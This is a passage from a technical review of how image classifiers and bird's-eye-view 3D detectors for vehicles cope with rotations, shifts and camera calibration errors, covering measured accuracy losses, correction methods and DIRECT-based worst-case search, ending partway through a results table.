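The measured trade-off is milder. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against pixel attacks withstood them on 71.0% of images, and one trained only against rotations and shifts withstood those on about 83%. Without a trade-off, a network trained against both could withstand both on up to 71.0% of images, but the best result was 65.7%. On MNIST, the best result was 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), the best jointly trained network also fell short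 of the specialised ones, except when the two attacks were combined.

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) replaced the worst-case rotation with a random one of up to 180 degrees. They trained the classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured its accuracy on unchanged images, under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, and under random rotation.

| Training | Unchanged | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
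|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Both at full strength from the start | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Both with gradually increasing strength | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |

Training on pixel attacks alone lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point, even though it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by almost 13 points. Training on rotations could not reduce resistance to pixel attacks of this size, because the standard network had none. Kamath and colleagues did find a conflict with weaker pixel attacks, which changed the network's prediction more often as the range of rotations in training widened.

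The conflict in the table is clearest when one network has to learn both tasks, and the training method causes part of it. The paper's method starts with weaker pixel attacks and a narrower range of rotations, then strengthens both in steps. This improved all three scores compared with training at full strength from the start. Training on one task after the other failed because the network forgot the first. When rotations came second, its accuracy under the pixel attack fell back to zero.

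Recognising a car at any angle, including upside down, is much harder than tolerating a two-degree roll, so these results do not show that tolerating small rotations would make a driving network worse at anything else.

Singla et al. (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove that building shift invariance into a network can create adversarial examples in a problem with just two images, one with a white dot and one with a black dot, on a grey background. If the dot's position must not matter, a linear classifier has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. Let grey be 0, white +1 and black −1, in an image of 1,000 pixels. The white-dot image has a total of 1, so darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.001 makes the total negative and changes the answer. A classifier that used only the dot's known position would tolerate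 a change of almost 1. Singla et al. also report that shift invariance reduced robustness on real datasets with realistic networks.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report the opposite for rotation and scale. When they added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks, accuracy under fast gradient sign and PGD attacks rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Part of their theory shows that an equivariant network's gradient has the same size for an image and its rotated copies, which makes the network equally vulnerable at every angle but not necessarily less vulnerable. They acknowledge that such networks remain sensitive to changes that do not resemble a rotation, and most pixel attacks are of that kind.

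Both findings can be true. Wang, Uddin and colleagues changed the layers, while Kamath and colleagues trained the same network, with either ordinary or equivariant layers, on narrower and wider ranges of rotation and compared the results. Extra layers may improve the features in general, and training on a wide range of rotations may still use up capacity that the network needs for something else. The evidence supports a moderate trade-off for large rotations on small images, but it is unclear whether one exists for the small rotations a camera mount might introduce.

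### Why norm-bounded attacks still matter

Pixel attacks are still useful because a norm limit covers every possible change up to a given size, including faint patterns that nobody has thought to test. A grid of rotations and shifts varies only three parameters. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, simply defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough, and cites attacks with stickers and 3D-printed objects that are difficult to describe mathematically.

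Pixel attacks are also useful because the problem is well defined. Anyone can check whether an image lies within the limit, and two laboratories that use the same ε are testing the same thing. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and notes that progress on it has still been slow. If defences fail on a problem this simple, there is little reason to trust them on a harder one. Research on pixel attacks has also supplied methods, such as worst-of-ten training.

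According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers broke more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks designed around each defence's weaknesses. The community then set up public leaderboards with fixed attack settings and shared code, which made results comparable. Studies of rotations and shifts have no equivalent. They test changes ranging from half-pixel shifts to 180-degree rotations, they fill the empty edges of the image in different ways, and some report an average while others report the worst case.

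## Camera misalignment and errors in 3D detection

A detector can find every pedestrian in its images and still misplace them on the road. It uses the extrinsic calibration to convert pixels into positions, and a one-degree error in that calibration displaces distant objects far more than a one-pixel image shift does.

### From a grid cell to a pixel

*BEVFormer* (2022) introduced a detector that several later studies of calibration errors use as their baseline. In the version that Pan and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

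1. It divides the area around the car into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell has a list of 256 numbers that will describe what is there.
2. Above every cell, it places four reference points at different heights.
3. For each camera, it uses the extrinsics to convert a reference point from the vehicle's coordinates to the camera's: X to the right, Y downwards and Z forwards.
4. It uses the intrinsics to find the pixel where this point should appear, at u = fX/Z + u₀ and v = fY/Z + v₀, where (u₀, v₀) is the image centre.
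5. It reads image features at a few learned positions around that pixel and adds them to the cell's description.
6. A final network turns the finished grid into 3D boxes.

The extrinsics enter at step 3, so a wrong stored angle affects every cell that the camera covers. Other detectors, such as BEVDepth, work in the opposite direction. They estimate a depth for each part of the image and use the calibration to decide which cell that part's features belong to, so a wrong angle puts the features in the wrong cell.

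### What a wrong angle does at 50 metres

If the stored yaw of the front camera is off by one degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres (50 × tan 1°) to the side of its true position, which is about a quarter of the width of a 3.5-metre lane.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw error of about one degree shifts the detector's reference points by 17.5 pixels. At 50 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 36 pixels, so the detector samples features from the car's edge instead of its centre. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers only 10 pixels, so the detector samples the background next to the pedestrian, and a cell 0.87 metres to the side receives the pedestrian's features. Where two cameras overlap and only one has a wrong angle, features from the same object can appear in two places.

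Pitch errors can matter much more for software that assumes a flat road. A camera 1.5 metres above the ground sees a point on the road 50 metres away at an angle of arctan(1.5/50), or 1.72 degrees, below the horizontal. To recover the distance, the software divides the camera height by the tangent of that angle. If the stored pitch is off by half a degree, the angle becomes 1.22 or 2.22 degrees, and the point appears at

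1.5 / tan 1.22° ≈ 71 m  or  1.5 / tan 2.22° ≈ 39 m.

For small errors, the distance error is roughly d²δ/h, where d is the distance, δ the pitch error in radians and h the camera height. Because the error grows with the square of the distance, it is small for nearby points. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a pitch error of half a degree shifts a point ten metres away by only about 0.6 metres. A pitch error of 1.72 degrees makes the line of sight to a point 50 metres away horizontal, so it never meets the road.

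BEVFormer does not depend on a flat road in this way. Half a degree of pitch error moves its reference points up or down by the equivalent of 0.44 metres at a distance of 50 metres, and the points at some of the four heights will probably still fall on the object. If only the stored angle is wrong, the depth estimate of a detector that works from the image also stays the same. But if the camera itself has tilted, everything in the image moves up or down, and a network that has learned to estimate distance from where objects touch the road will get the distance wrong.

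At long range, errors in the camera's stored position matter less than errors in its stored rotation. A position error of 10 centimetres displaces every object by 10 centimetres, whereas a rotation error of 0.1 degrees displaces objects by that much at 57 metres and by more beyond that.

### What turns a camera, and by how much

Small mechanical changes can cause errors of this size. If one end of a 10-centimetre camera bracket sits a millimetre too high, the camera tilts by 0.57 degrees. Many cars have their forward camera behind the windscreen, so replacing the glass can also change the camera's angle. Heat has a smaller effect. A plastic part of the same length grows by about a third of a millimetre when it warms by 50°C, which tilts the camera by about 0.2 degrees if it lifts one end of the bracket. These figures are calculations for an imagined bracket, not measurements from cars.

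If a load makes the rear suspension of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase sink by five centimetres, the body and all its cameras pitch up by about one degree. Braking pitches them down. Neither changes the cameras' angles relative to the body, so a detector that reports positions relative to the body still has the right extrinsics, but software that assumes a fixed angle between camera and road uses the wrong angle.

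Load can also cause a lasting error. According to *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021), the usual procedure calibrates cameras against the road surface and assumes the suspension is in its standard position. If the car is heavily loaded during calibration, the stored angles will be wrong from then on. *Efficient Extrinsic Calibration of Multi-Sensor 3D LiDAR Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds wear and wind as causes of misalignment, since wind can turn a sensor sideways.

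Vibration changes the angles much faster. In *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*, Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026) mounted two cameras 1.2 metres apart on a car and drove it on a highway. The cameras' relative roll, pitch and yaw varied significantly from one frame to the next. The researchers work for NODAR, which sells software that corrects such movements, but the effect follows from simple physics. Under the same force, a beam's bending angle grows with the square of its length, so a one-metre beam bends by 100 times the angle of a ten-centimetre one.

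A stereo system is especially sensitive because it calculates distance from the small difference between two views. The paper gives the distance error as

Δz = (z² / B) Δθ,

where z is the distance, B the spacing of the cameras and Δθ the angular error in radians. With cameras 1.2 metres apart, a relative yaw error of only 0.01 degrees changes a distance of 50 metres by 0.36 metres. A single camera on a short bracket should vibrate less, and the same error would displace its objects by under a centimetre.

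In *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Xia, Fadadu and colleagues at Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, used errors of up to one degree per axis to represent the effects of vibration, impacts and heat. They chose this range as realistic and did not measure it on vehicles, but they found unnoticed misalignment in many recordings in their own curated dataset. Errors of one degree or less are thus a sensible starting point for tests, though many published experiments use larger ones.

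### Calibration errors in BEV detectors

*BEVFormer* includes an early test of camera misalignment on nuScenes, which adds random errors to the stored rotation and position of the cameras and leaves the images unchanged. At the highest noise level, the errors have a standard deviation of two degrees per axis for rotation and about 4.5 centimetres for position. At this level, a version of the detector that uses only the current frame fell from 44.8 to 38.0 NDS, a loss of 15.2%. The full version, which also uses earlier frames, lost 14.3%. A version that reads features only at the exact reference points lost 17.3%, presumably because it cannot use the positions around a displaced point, which sometimes still fall on the object.

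Some detectors use the calibration less directly. PETR uses the camera's parameters to calculate a 3D position code for each image feature, and learns to match features with objects through these codes. In *PETRv2* (2022), random rotation errors of up to eight degrees lowered the mAP of PETR by 6.3 points and that of its successor, PETRv2, by 4.1. *CAPE* (2023) computes the position codes in each camera's own coordinates instead of one shared system. With errors of up to four degrees, it lost 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for PETRv2.

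CAPE did much worse in the tests by Pan and colleagues, losing 4.9 points at errors of up to three degrees. They disturbed five of the six cameras, drew a separate error for each axis and added position errors of up to 10 centimetres. The maximum angle alone is therefore not enough to compare two experiments. All these tests use random errors rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

Pan and colleagues also tested smaller errors than those in their main test. The table gives mAP at their smallest setting, with errors of up to three degrees and 10 centimetres per axis. "Changing" means that each frame has a new random error, and "constant" means that the whole test uses one error. NCGR is their modification of BEVFormer.

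| Detector | Correct calibration | Front camera, changing | Front camera, constant | Five cameras, changing | Five cameras, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 41.7 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 29.2 |
| CAPE | 44.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 33.8 |
| NCGR | 41.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 30.8 |

Constant errors appear far more harmful than changing ones mostly because they were larger. Each constant error was set to three degrees on every axis, while the changing errors could take any value up to three degrees and were typically about 1.7. Changing errors of up to six degrees, typically about 3.5 per axis, are a fairer comparison. With five cameras affected, they reduced BEVFormer's score to 28.0 and CAPE's to 32.9, close to the 29.2 and 33.8 under constant errors of three degrees.

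Changing calibration errors affect speed estimates more than constant ones. In the same comparison, BEVFormer's average velocity error rose from 0.39 metres per second with correct calibration to 0.42 under constant errors and 0.55 under changing ones. For CAPE, the figures were 0.33, 0.35 and 0.51. A constant error leaves a parked car in one wrong place, whereas a changing error makes it jump between frames as if it were moving. A bent bracket would cause a constant error and vibration a changing one, though vibration would hardly cause independent jumps of several degrees per frame.

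The effect also depends on which cameras are misaligned. With constant errors of three degrees in both front-side cameras, BEVFormer scored 36.8 mAP, slightly more than the 36.4 it scored with an error in the front camera alone. When the rear camera had an error as well, the score fell to 32.4. The tests used only one fixed selection of cameras for each number of misaligned cameras, so the results do not show how the damage generally grows with that number.

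*PETRv2* reports that its detector lost 13.2 points of mAP without the rear camera, 5.1 without the front camera, and 2.9 on average without one of the others. With a constant three-degree error in the front camera, BEVFormer lost 5.3 points and CAPE 5.8, about as much as PETRv2 lost without its front camera. At 15 degrees, the losses rose to 14 and 17 points. The detectors differ, but the comparison suggests that a badly misaligned camera can do more harm than a missing one, because its features are put in the wrong place. It might then be better to switch such a camera off, if the car can detect the misalignment.

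### Training with errors and correcting them in the detector

The simplest remedy is to add errors to the calibration during training, so that the network learns to rely less on exact calibration. After BEVFormer was trained with rotation errors with a standard deviation of one degree, a two-degree error reduced its NDS by 8.9%, compared with 14.3% before. This adds no computation to the finished detector.

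Pan and colleagues combined such training with a correction step. For each grid cell and camera, NCGR predicts how far to move the reference points in the image where the detector reads features. It multiplies this offset by a factor between 0 and 1 that a small network computes for each camera. During training, the detector processes each frame with the correct calibration and again with a disturbed one, and learns to make the second grid resemble the first.

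When five cameras were misaligned by up to 15 degrees, with the errors changing from frame to frame, NCGR scored 39.7 NDS, compared with 28.0 for BEVFormer and 33.2 for CAPE. On correctly calibrated data, it scored 52.0 against BEVFormer's 51.8. Processing a frame took 217 milliseconds instead of 205, an increase of about 6%.

The correction step accounts for less of the gain over BEVFormer than the method's design suggests. When Pan and colleagues switched off the offsets in the trained network, it still scored 34.3, so more than half of the gain remained and must come from the training. The offsets also corrected only a small part of the geometric error. Of the six layers that compute them, only the last clearly moved the reference points closer to their correct positions, reducing the average error from 254.6 to 243.8 pixels.

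One likely reason is that the factor for each camera depends only on image features. If the stored calibration is wrong but the image is unchanged, the factor does not change either, so it cannot reflect the size of the calibration error. The offsets also depend on what each grid cell has collected so far, which may contain contradictions between cameras, but these are only indirect evidence of the error.

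At three degrees of misalignment, CAPE had higher mAP than NCGR in every setting. NCGR was clearly better only when at least three cameras were misaligned by about nine degrees or more, far beyond the half-degree error of a slightly crooked bracket.

### Roadside cameras

Misalignment is a harder problem for pole-mounted roadside cameras, which give automated vehicles a view past obstacles. These cameras cover longer distances, heat or strain can slowly bend their supports, and passing lorries shake them. In *RECO*, Du, He and Lu (2026) tested detectors for such cameras on DAIR-V2X-I, a dataset of Chinese road intersections whose grid reaches 140 metres from the camera.

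Every detector was trained with random yaw errors centred on zero, to imitate shaking, and tested with the same random errors plus a lasting shift of 1 or 2 in either direction. The shift is presumably in degrees, but the paper does not state the unit. The table gives average precision for easily visible cars. BEVHeight and its successor BEVHeight++ use estimated heights to place image features. "One correction" is a version of RECO that estimates a single camera correction for the whole scene.

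| Method | Shift −2 | Shift −1 | No lasting shift | Shift +1 | Shift +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | 18.0 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 10.3 |
| BEVHeight++ | 13.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 | 52.6 | 16.5 |
| One correction | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| RECO | 49.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.4 |

Geometry explains much of the collapse in detection accuracy. At the 50% overlap threshold used here, a detection of a car 1.8 metres wide fails if it is more than 0.6 metres off to the side, and one degree of yaw causes an error that large at 34 metres. Training on camera shake did not make BEVHeight or BEVHeight++ robust to a permanent camera rotation.

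RECO estimates two corrections of the camera's rotation and position, one for nearby objects and one for distant ones. It also predicts a boundary between the two zones and blends the corrections around it with the weight

g = σ((r − b) / τ),

where r is the distance from the camera, b the boundary and τ the width of the transition. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the near correction gradually gives way to the far one.

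A camera has one position and one direction, so a single correct estimate of both would work at every distance. Du and colleagues argue that a network struggles to learn this estimate because position errors dominate nearby, angle errors dominate far away, and the training examples are spread unevenly over distance. Their results support this, since the single correction left the detector almost unaffected by lasting shifts but halved its score when there was no shift.

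The evidence for errors in camera height is less clear. RECO outscored BEVHeight++ by 72.6 to 55.8 without a lasting shift and by 57.3 to 31.2 at a shift of +2, but at −1 BEVHeight++ scored higher, 42.5 to 37.4. The paper reports two different scores for BEVHeight, 58.6 and 48.3, under what appear to be the same conditions. It has no results for undisturbed calibration, so it is unknown whether RECO's robustness reduces its accuracy on a well-calibrated camera.

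### Detectors without calibration

Calibration errors don't affect a detector that doesn't use calibration. *Multi-Camera Calibration Free BEV Representation for 3D Object Detection* (Jiang, Meng et al., 2022) introduced CFT, the first BEV detector of this kind to compete with others on nuScenes. CFT learns from examples which parts of the images correspond to which grid cells. To reduce computation, it divides the grid into quarters and collects features for each from only three of the six cameras. It also estimates a height for each cell to help match cells with images.

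On correctly calibrated data, CFT scored 44.5 NDS, close to the 44.8 that BEVFormer scored without using earlier frames. CFT's mAP was lower, at 33.5 compared with 37.5, so it found or placed objects less reliably, but it made up for this mainly with better velocity estimates. When the researchers added errors to the stored extrinsics, BEVFormer lost up to 6.8 points of NDS and PETR up to 7.6, while CFT's score stayed the same.

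That last result follows from the design and doesn't show how CFT performs when a camera actually moves. CFT learned where objects appear when the cameras are in their usual positions. If the front camera turns by one degree, objects shift in the image, and CFT has no input that specifies the rotation. Unless it can infer the rotation from the scene, it will misplace an object 50 metres away by 0.87 metres, the same error as a detector with an outdated calibration. That detector can be given new calibration values, but CFT would need retraining, as it would for a car model with its cameras in different places.

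*BEVFormer* tried a compromise that uses the calibration only to decide which cameras can see a cell, then lets the cell collect features from those cameras' entire images. At the two-degree noise level, this version lost only 4.0% of its NDS and scored 38.8, compared with 38.0 for the standard single-frame version. But those figures imply a score of about 40.4 with correct calibration, 4.4 points below the standard version, so the loss of accuracy in normal conditions is much larger than the gain under noise.

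Newer designs may avoid this loss. *MapLightning* (2026) maps lanes and road edges from camera images without explicitly using extrinsics. It scored 35.3 mAP on nuScenes at every level of calibration noise. A method that projects image features onto a BEV grid scored 26.7 mAP without noise, 12.8 with the largest rotation errors and 7.5 with the largest position errors. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the extrinsics. Like the test of CFT, it also changed only the stored calibration values and did not move a camera.

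### Cameras combined with lidar

A system that combines cameras with lidar must match pixels to lidar points. Xia and colleagues studied this matching on highway recordings from trucks, with labelled vehicles up to 500 metres away. Heavy trucks have to recognise obstacles early because they take a long distance to stop. At 450 metres, a misalignment of five milliradians (0.29 degrees) between camera and lidar shifts an object's position by 2.25 metres, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

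One study rotated the lidar points by up to one degree about each axis and measured how well two detectors found vehicles, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A prediction needed only 10% overlap with the real vehicle to count as correct. For SpotNet, a detector that anchors its boxes to lidar points, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.360 at 200 to 300 metres and from 0.640 to 0.220 at 400 to 500 metres. A one-degree rotation can shift a point 250 metres away by 4.4 metres, so SpotNet was combining lidar points from a vehicle with pixels from the background.

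Training with random rotations of up to one degree removed almost all of the loss from misalignment. At 200 to 300 metres, SpotNet then scored 0.789 on misaligned data and 0.794 on correctly aligned data, the latter 1.2% below its score without this training. At 400 to 500 metres, the drop was 3.1%. The other detector, a version of CenterNet that also receives lidar data, improved from 0.177 to 0.250 even on data that was supposedly well aligned. Unnoticed misalignment in the recordings explains part of this gain, but the researchers also saw gains at very long range where the alignment was accurate.

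The same network estimates the angle between the two sensors, and the system averages these estimates over five seconds, ignoring uncertain ones. The average error was 0.014 degrees in yaw, 0.029 in pitch and 0.045 in roll. The yaw error corresponds to 11 centimetres at 450 metres. Roll is harder to estimate because it moves the edges of the image most, and these often show only sky or nearby road. Using the estimate to realign the lidar points barely improved the score at 200 to 300 metres, because training had already made SpotNet tolerant of misalignment. At 400 to 500 metres, it raised the score from 0.601 to 0.626.

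Fused detectors have been much more robust in tests at shorter range. *TransFusion* (2022) proposes objects from lidar alone, then searches the image for features that match each proposal, instead of tying every lidar point to a fixed pixel. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that TransFusion lost less than one point on average under rotation and position errors, while DETR3D, which uses only cameras, was the most sensitive detector in the comparison. *PoIFusion* (2024) reports 69.4 mAP with position errors of up to a metre, 4.1 points more than its version without cameras.

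These results are consistent with SpotNet's collapse in performance. PoIFusion's test contained no rotation errors, and a rotation causes much smaller errors at 50 metres than at 250. The detector's design also matters, because if lidar alone determines where an object is, a misaligned camera can cause a wrong label but will hardly move the box.

### Recalibrating on the road

The remaining remedy is to recalibrate the camera, which a car can do while driving. *Online Extrinsic Camera Calibration for Temporally Consistent IPM Using Lane Boundary Observations* (Lee, Baik et al., 2020) uses lane markings for this. On a straight road, parallel lines meet in the image at a vanishing point, whose position gives the camera's pitch and yaw. The method then finds the roll and height at which the lane has its expected width, and smooths all the estimates over time with a Kalman filter.

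This method gives the camera's angles relative to the road, which software that assumes a flat road needs. A car tipping forward under braking therefore looks like a camera that has tilted down. The method also needs visible, parallel markings.

Camera misalignment can be corrected on roads without markings by comparing the camera's images with lidar data. *Temporal and Spatial Online Integrated Calibration for Camera and LiDAR* (2022) reports that its method largely corrected errors of two degrees per axis within five frames. The method was somewhat weaker at correcting pitch because it matches vertical lines, such as tree trunks, which still line up when the image shifts up or down.

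Comparing the camera with the lidar reveals only the angle between them. If the camera moved, aligning the lidar with it leaves both misaligned with the car. *FlowCalib* (2026) therefore checks a lidar against the vehicle, using the apparent motion of the surroundings between scans. It classified 90% of cases correctly when the errors were between two and five degrees, but only 74% when they were between half a degree and two degrees. The smaller errors are more plausible in a car, and an error of one degree halved SpotNet's score at long range.

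A calibration that looks accurate in the workshop can also be poor on the road. Wang (2025), in *Click-Calib*, notes that the wide-angle cameras around a car are usually calibrated with printed patterns within about five metres of it. An error of 0.2 degrees displaces a point by less than two centimetres at that distance but by 17 centimetres at 50 metres. Wang instead has a person click on ground points that two neighbouring cameras both see, then adjusts the stored camera positions and angles so that both cameras place each point at the same spot. In one example, this reduced the average disagreement between cameras from 0.51 to 0.21 metres.

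Updating the calibration after a camera moves does not always restore a detector's accuracy. *BEVHeight++* reports a roadside test that changes the image and calibration together. Roll and pitch changes, mostly of less than three degrees, cut BEVFormer's score for vehicles from 50.7 to 16.4 and BEVDepth's from 60.8 to 9.5. Hashimoto and colleagues had similarly found that a driving model planned much worse when given correct but unfamiliar camera positions. A detector trained on only one set of camera angles has not learned to use the accurate values that recalibration provides. Besides recalibration, it would need training on varied camera angles with matching images.

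## Searching for the worst rotation or shift

Tests with random calibration errors can miss the most harmful errors. In their constant-error test, Pan and colleagues fix the size of each error and choose only its sign at random, once for the whole test. With five misaligned cameras, each with errors in three angles and three distances, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of signs, and the test uses one of them.

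Engstrom and colleagues could try all 775 points of a grid because they had one image and three parameters. A BEV detector receives six images at once. If each image can be stretched and shifted both horizontally and vertically, there are 24 parameters, and a grid with only three values per parameter has 3²⁴ points, or about 282 billion. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2,000 queries (runs of a BEV detector on a changed input) took about eight minutes. At that speed, searching the grid for a single frame would take more than 2,000 years, and even a grid with two values per parameter would take about a month and a half.

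On classifiers, following the gradient did little better than a single random try, which leaves global search algorithms. These choose each new test point from the results so far. Most of the work on rotations and shifts uses one called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", which Donald Jones and two colleagues published in 1993.

### How DIRECT works

Let f(x) be the number to minimise. For a classifier, this can be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K limits how steep it can be:

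|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

If f changes by at most K per unit of distance, it cannot fall below f(c) − Kd anywhere in a box with centre c and corners a distance d away. If K is known, a search can measure f at the centre of each box and keep splitting the box with the lowest bound. But K is usually unknown for a neural network, and a cautiously high guess makes the search spend most of its time on large, unpromising boxes.

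DIRECT gets by without a value for K. Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, describe these steps:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the permitted set is a single box, and evaluate f at its centre.
2. Select every box that would have the lowest bound for at least one value of K. For box j this means f(cⱼ) − Kdⱼ ≤ f(cᵢ) − Kdᵢ for all other boxes i. The bound must also beat the best value so far by a small margin, which rules out tiny boxes with nothing to gain.
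3. Divide each selected box into thirds along its longest sides, and evaluate f at the centres of the new outer boxes. The middle box keeps the old centre.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

A small K favours boxes with a low value at the centre, and a large K favours big boxes that the search has barely explored. DIRECT selects the best boxes for every K, so each round includes both kinds.

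In a made-up example, a camera can roll up to 1.35 degrees either way, and a classifier has a margin of 5.0 at zero degrees.

| Round | Boxes selected | New angles tested | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole range | −0.9°, +0.9° | 4.2, 3.0 |
| 2 | Around +0.9° | +0.6°, +1.2° | 1.2, 3.5 |
| 3 | Around +0.6° and around −0.9° | +0.5°, +0.7°, −1.2°, −0.6° | −0.4, 1.8, 4.4, 4.5 |

Round 1 leaves three boxes, each 0.9 degrees wide. Since they are equally large, the one with the lowest margin has the lowest bound whatever K is, so round 2 splits only that box, the one around +0.9°, into boxes 0.3 degrees wide. The small box around +0.6° now has the bound 1.2 − 0.15K, and the large one around −0.9° has 4.2 − 0.45K. The small box has the lower bound if K is below 10 per degree, and the large box does if K is above that, so DIRECT splits both and finds an error at +0.5°. This took nine evaluations,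 whereas a grid with the same spacing of 0.1 degrees has 27 points.

DIRECT does not select the box around zero degrees before round 4, because no value of K makes its bound of 5.0 − 0.45K the lowest. In round 4 it is the largest box left, so DIRECT selects it. Every round includes a box of the largest size, since a high enough K makes that box's bound the lowest, and so the search never permanently excludes any part of the range.

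When there are several parameters, DIRECT tests new points by changing one parameter at a time from the centre of a box. It divides the box first along the parameter that gave the best value, so the best new points get the biggest boxes and the search soon returns to them.

Jones and Martins say the method works comfortably with up to about six variables. On the simple function 1 + x₁ + … + x₅, the original version needed 14,492 evaluations to come within 1% of the minimum, though later changes to the selection and division rules cut this to 192. Adding a third variable with no effect to a two-variable problem raised the number of evaluations from 51 to 839. The method can just about handle the six parameters for one camera's position and orientation, or a bent roof rack that tilts all the cameras together. Six cameras that move independently are much harder.

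DIRECT is also slow when the worst case lies at the edge of the range, because it tests only the centres of boxes. In the example, the largest roll it can test is 0.9 degrees after one division, 1.2 after two and 1.3 after three. This matters for a camera mount because the largest permitted movement will often be among the most harmful.

### GeoRobust

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted DIRECT to image classifiers in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, calling the method GeoRobust. They proved that rotating, scaling and shifting an image with bilinear interpolation is Lipschitz continuous. This holds because moving the sampling point by one pixel changes the interpolated value by at most the full brightness range, and a small change of angle moves each point by a limited distance. If the network is also Lipschitz continuous, then the margin is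 Lipschitz continuous as well.

GeoRobust differs from plain DIRECT in three ways. It can select several boxes of the same size in one round, because a graphics processor evaluates a batch of images in hardly more time than one. It stops dividing a box after a set number of trisections, so the search moves to other regions. It also estimates how low the margin could go. This estimate is the lowest margin found, minus the steepest slope observed so far times the distance from the centre to the edge of the box where that margin was found. If the estimate is above zero, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

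"Verified" is too strong a word, because the slope between tested points can always be steeper than the slopes seen so far. After round 2 of the example, the steepest observed slope is 6 per degree, between +0.6° and +0.9°. The estimate is 1.2 − 6 × 0.15 = 0.3, so the whole range would count as safe. One round later the search finds an error at +0.5°, because the margin falls by 16 per degree there. Such mistakes should be rarer in real runs, which use hundreds of evaluations and far smaller boxes. The estimate also covers only the box with the lowest margin, and the true minimum may be in another.

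GeoRobust finds errors efficiently. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of unchanged ImageNet images correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. The table shows the percentage of images that still counted as correct, with the average or fixed number of queries per image in brackets.

| Changes allowed | GeoRobust | Random tries | Grid |
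|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58 (667) | 58 (2,000) | 58 (2,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46 (1,187) | 51 (6,000) | 49 (10,000) |
| Rotation, shift and scaling | 46 (1,295) | 49 (8,000) | 46 (100,000) |

For rotation alone, any of the three methods is adequate. With all the changes combined, GeoRobust matched the grid search in 4.5 seconds per image instead of 251. The comparison slightly overstates GeoRobust's performance if, like the paper's other tests, it counts an image with an estimate below zero as a failure even when the search has found no actual error.

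The difference between the two ways of counting can be large. In a benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers under the same changes, another ResNet-50 stayed correct on 54.0% of images after GeoRobust's search, but only 31.1% had a positive estimate. For Swin, a transformer, the figures were 34.6% and 13.2%. Images that stayed correct but had no positive estimate are undecided. The most robust network, a large transformer called BEiT, was correct on 85.6% of unchanged images and 65.6% after the search. The rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image are again much larger than a loose mount would allow.

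### Ten bird's-eye-view detectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to BEV detection, in a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. Their first problem was what to optimise. On nuScenes, a predicted box can drift without any effect on mAP until it crosses a distance threshold, and then the score jumps, so mAP often gives a search no hint of which direction is worse. They replaced it with

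L = Σᵥ min(min D(ŷᵥ, yᵥ), τ).

L is the sum, over all real objects yᵥ, of the distance on the ground to the nearest predicted box of the same class, with each distance capped at τ. With a cap of two metres, a box half a metre off adds 0.5 and a missed object adds 2. The search looks for the perturbation with the highest L. On the tested frames, the number of correctly matched objects fell steadily as L rose.

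L does not count false detections or confidence. In the appendix by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adding a confidence term did not strengthen the search in seven of eight settings. A more serious limitation is that L still jumps when a detector's confidence drops and a box disappears, because that object's share goes from 0.5 to 2 at once.

The BEV detectors in this study could process only one frame at a time, so GeoRobust's batches would have saved nothing. The new version, SimpleDIRECT, therefore splits only a few boxes per round. It ranks the candidates by

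I = L(θ) + ½ δK̂,

where θ is the centre of the box, δ its size and K̂ the steepest slope observed around it. It splits the top-ranked boxes and always adds the largest one, which keeps DIRECT's promise to reach every part of the range eventually. Three boxes per round worked best.

To compare search methods, the researchers ran each one on five nuScenes frames, using the detector PETR with two different backbones. Each search could use up to 2,000 queries and could stretch and shift each camera image by up to 10% of its size. The table gives the average number of objects per frame that the detector still matched, so lower numbers indicate a more harmful perturbation.

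| Method | PETR with ResNet-50 | PETR with VoVNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 38.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Maximum change, one direction | 19.2 | 13.4 | – |
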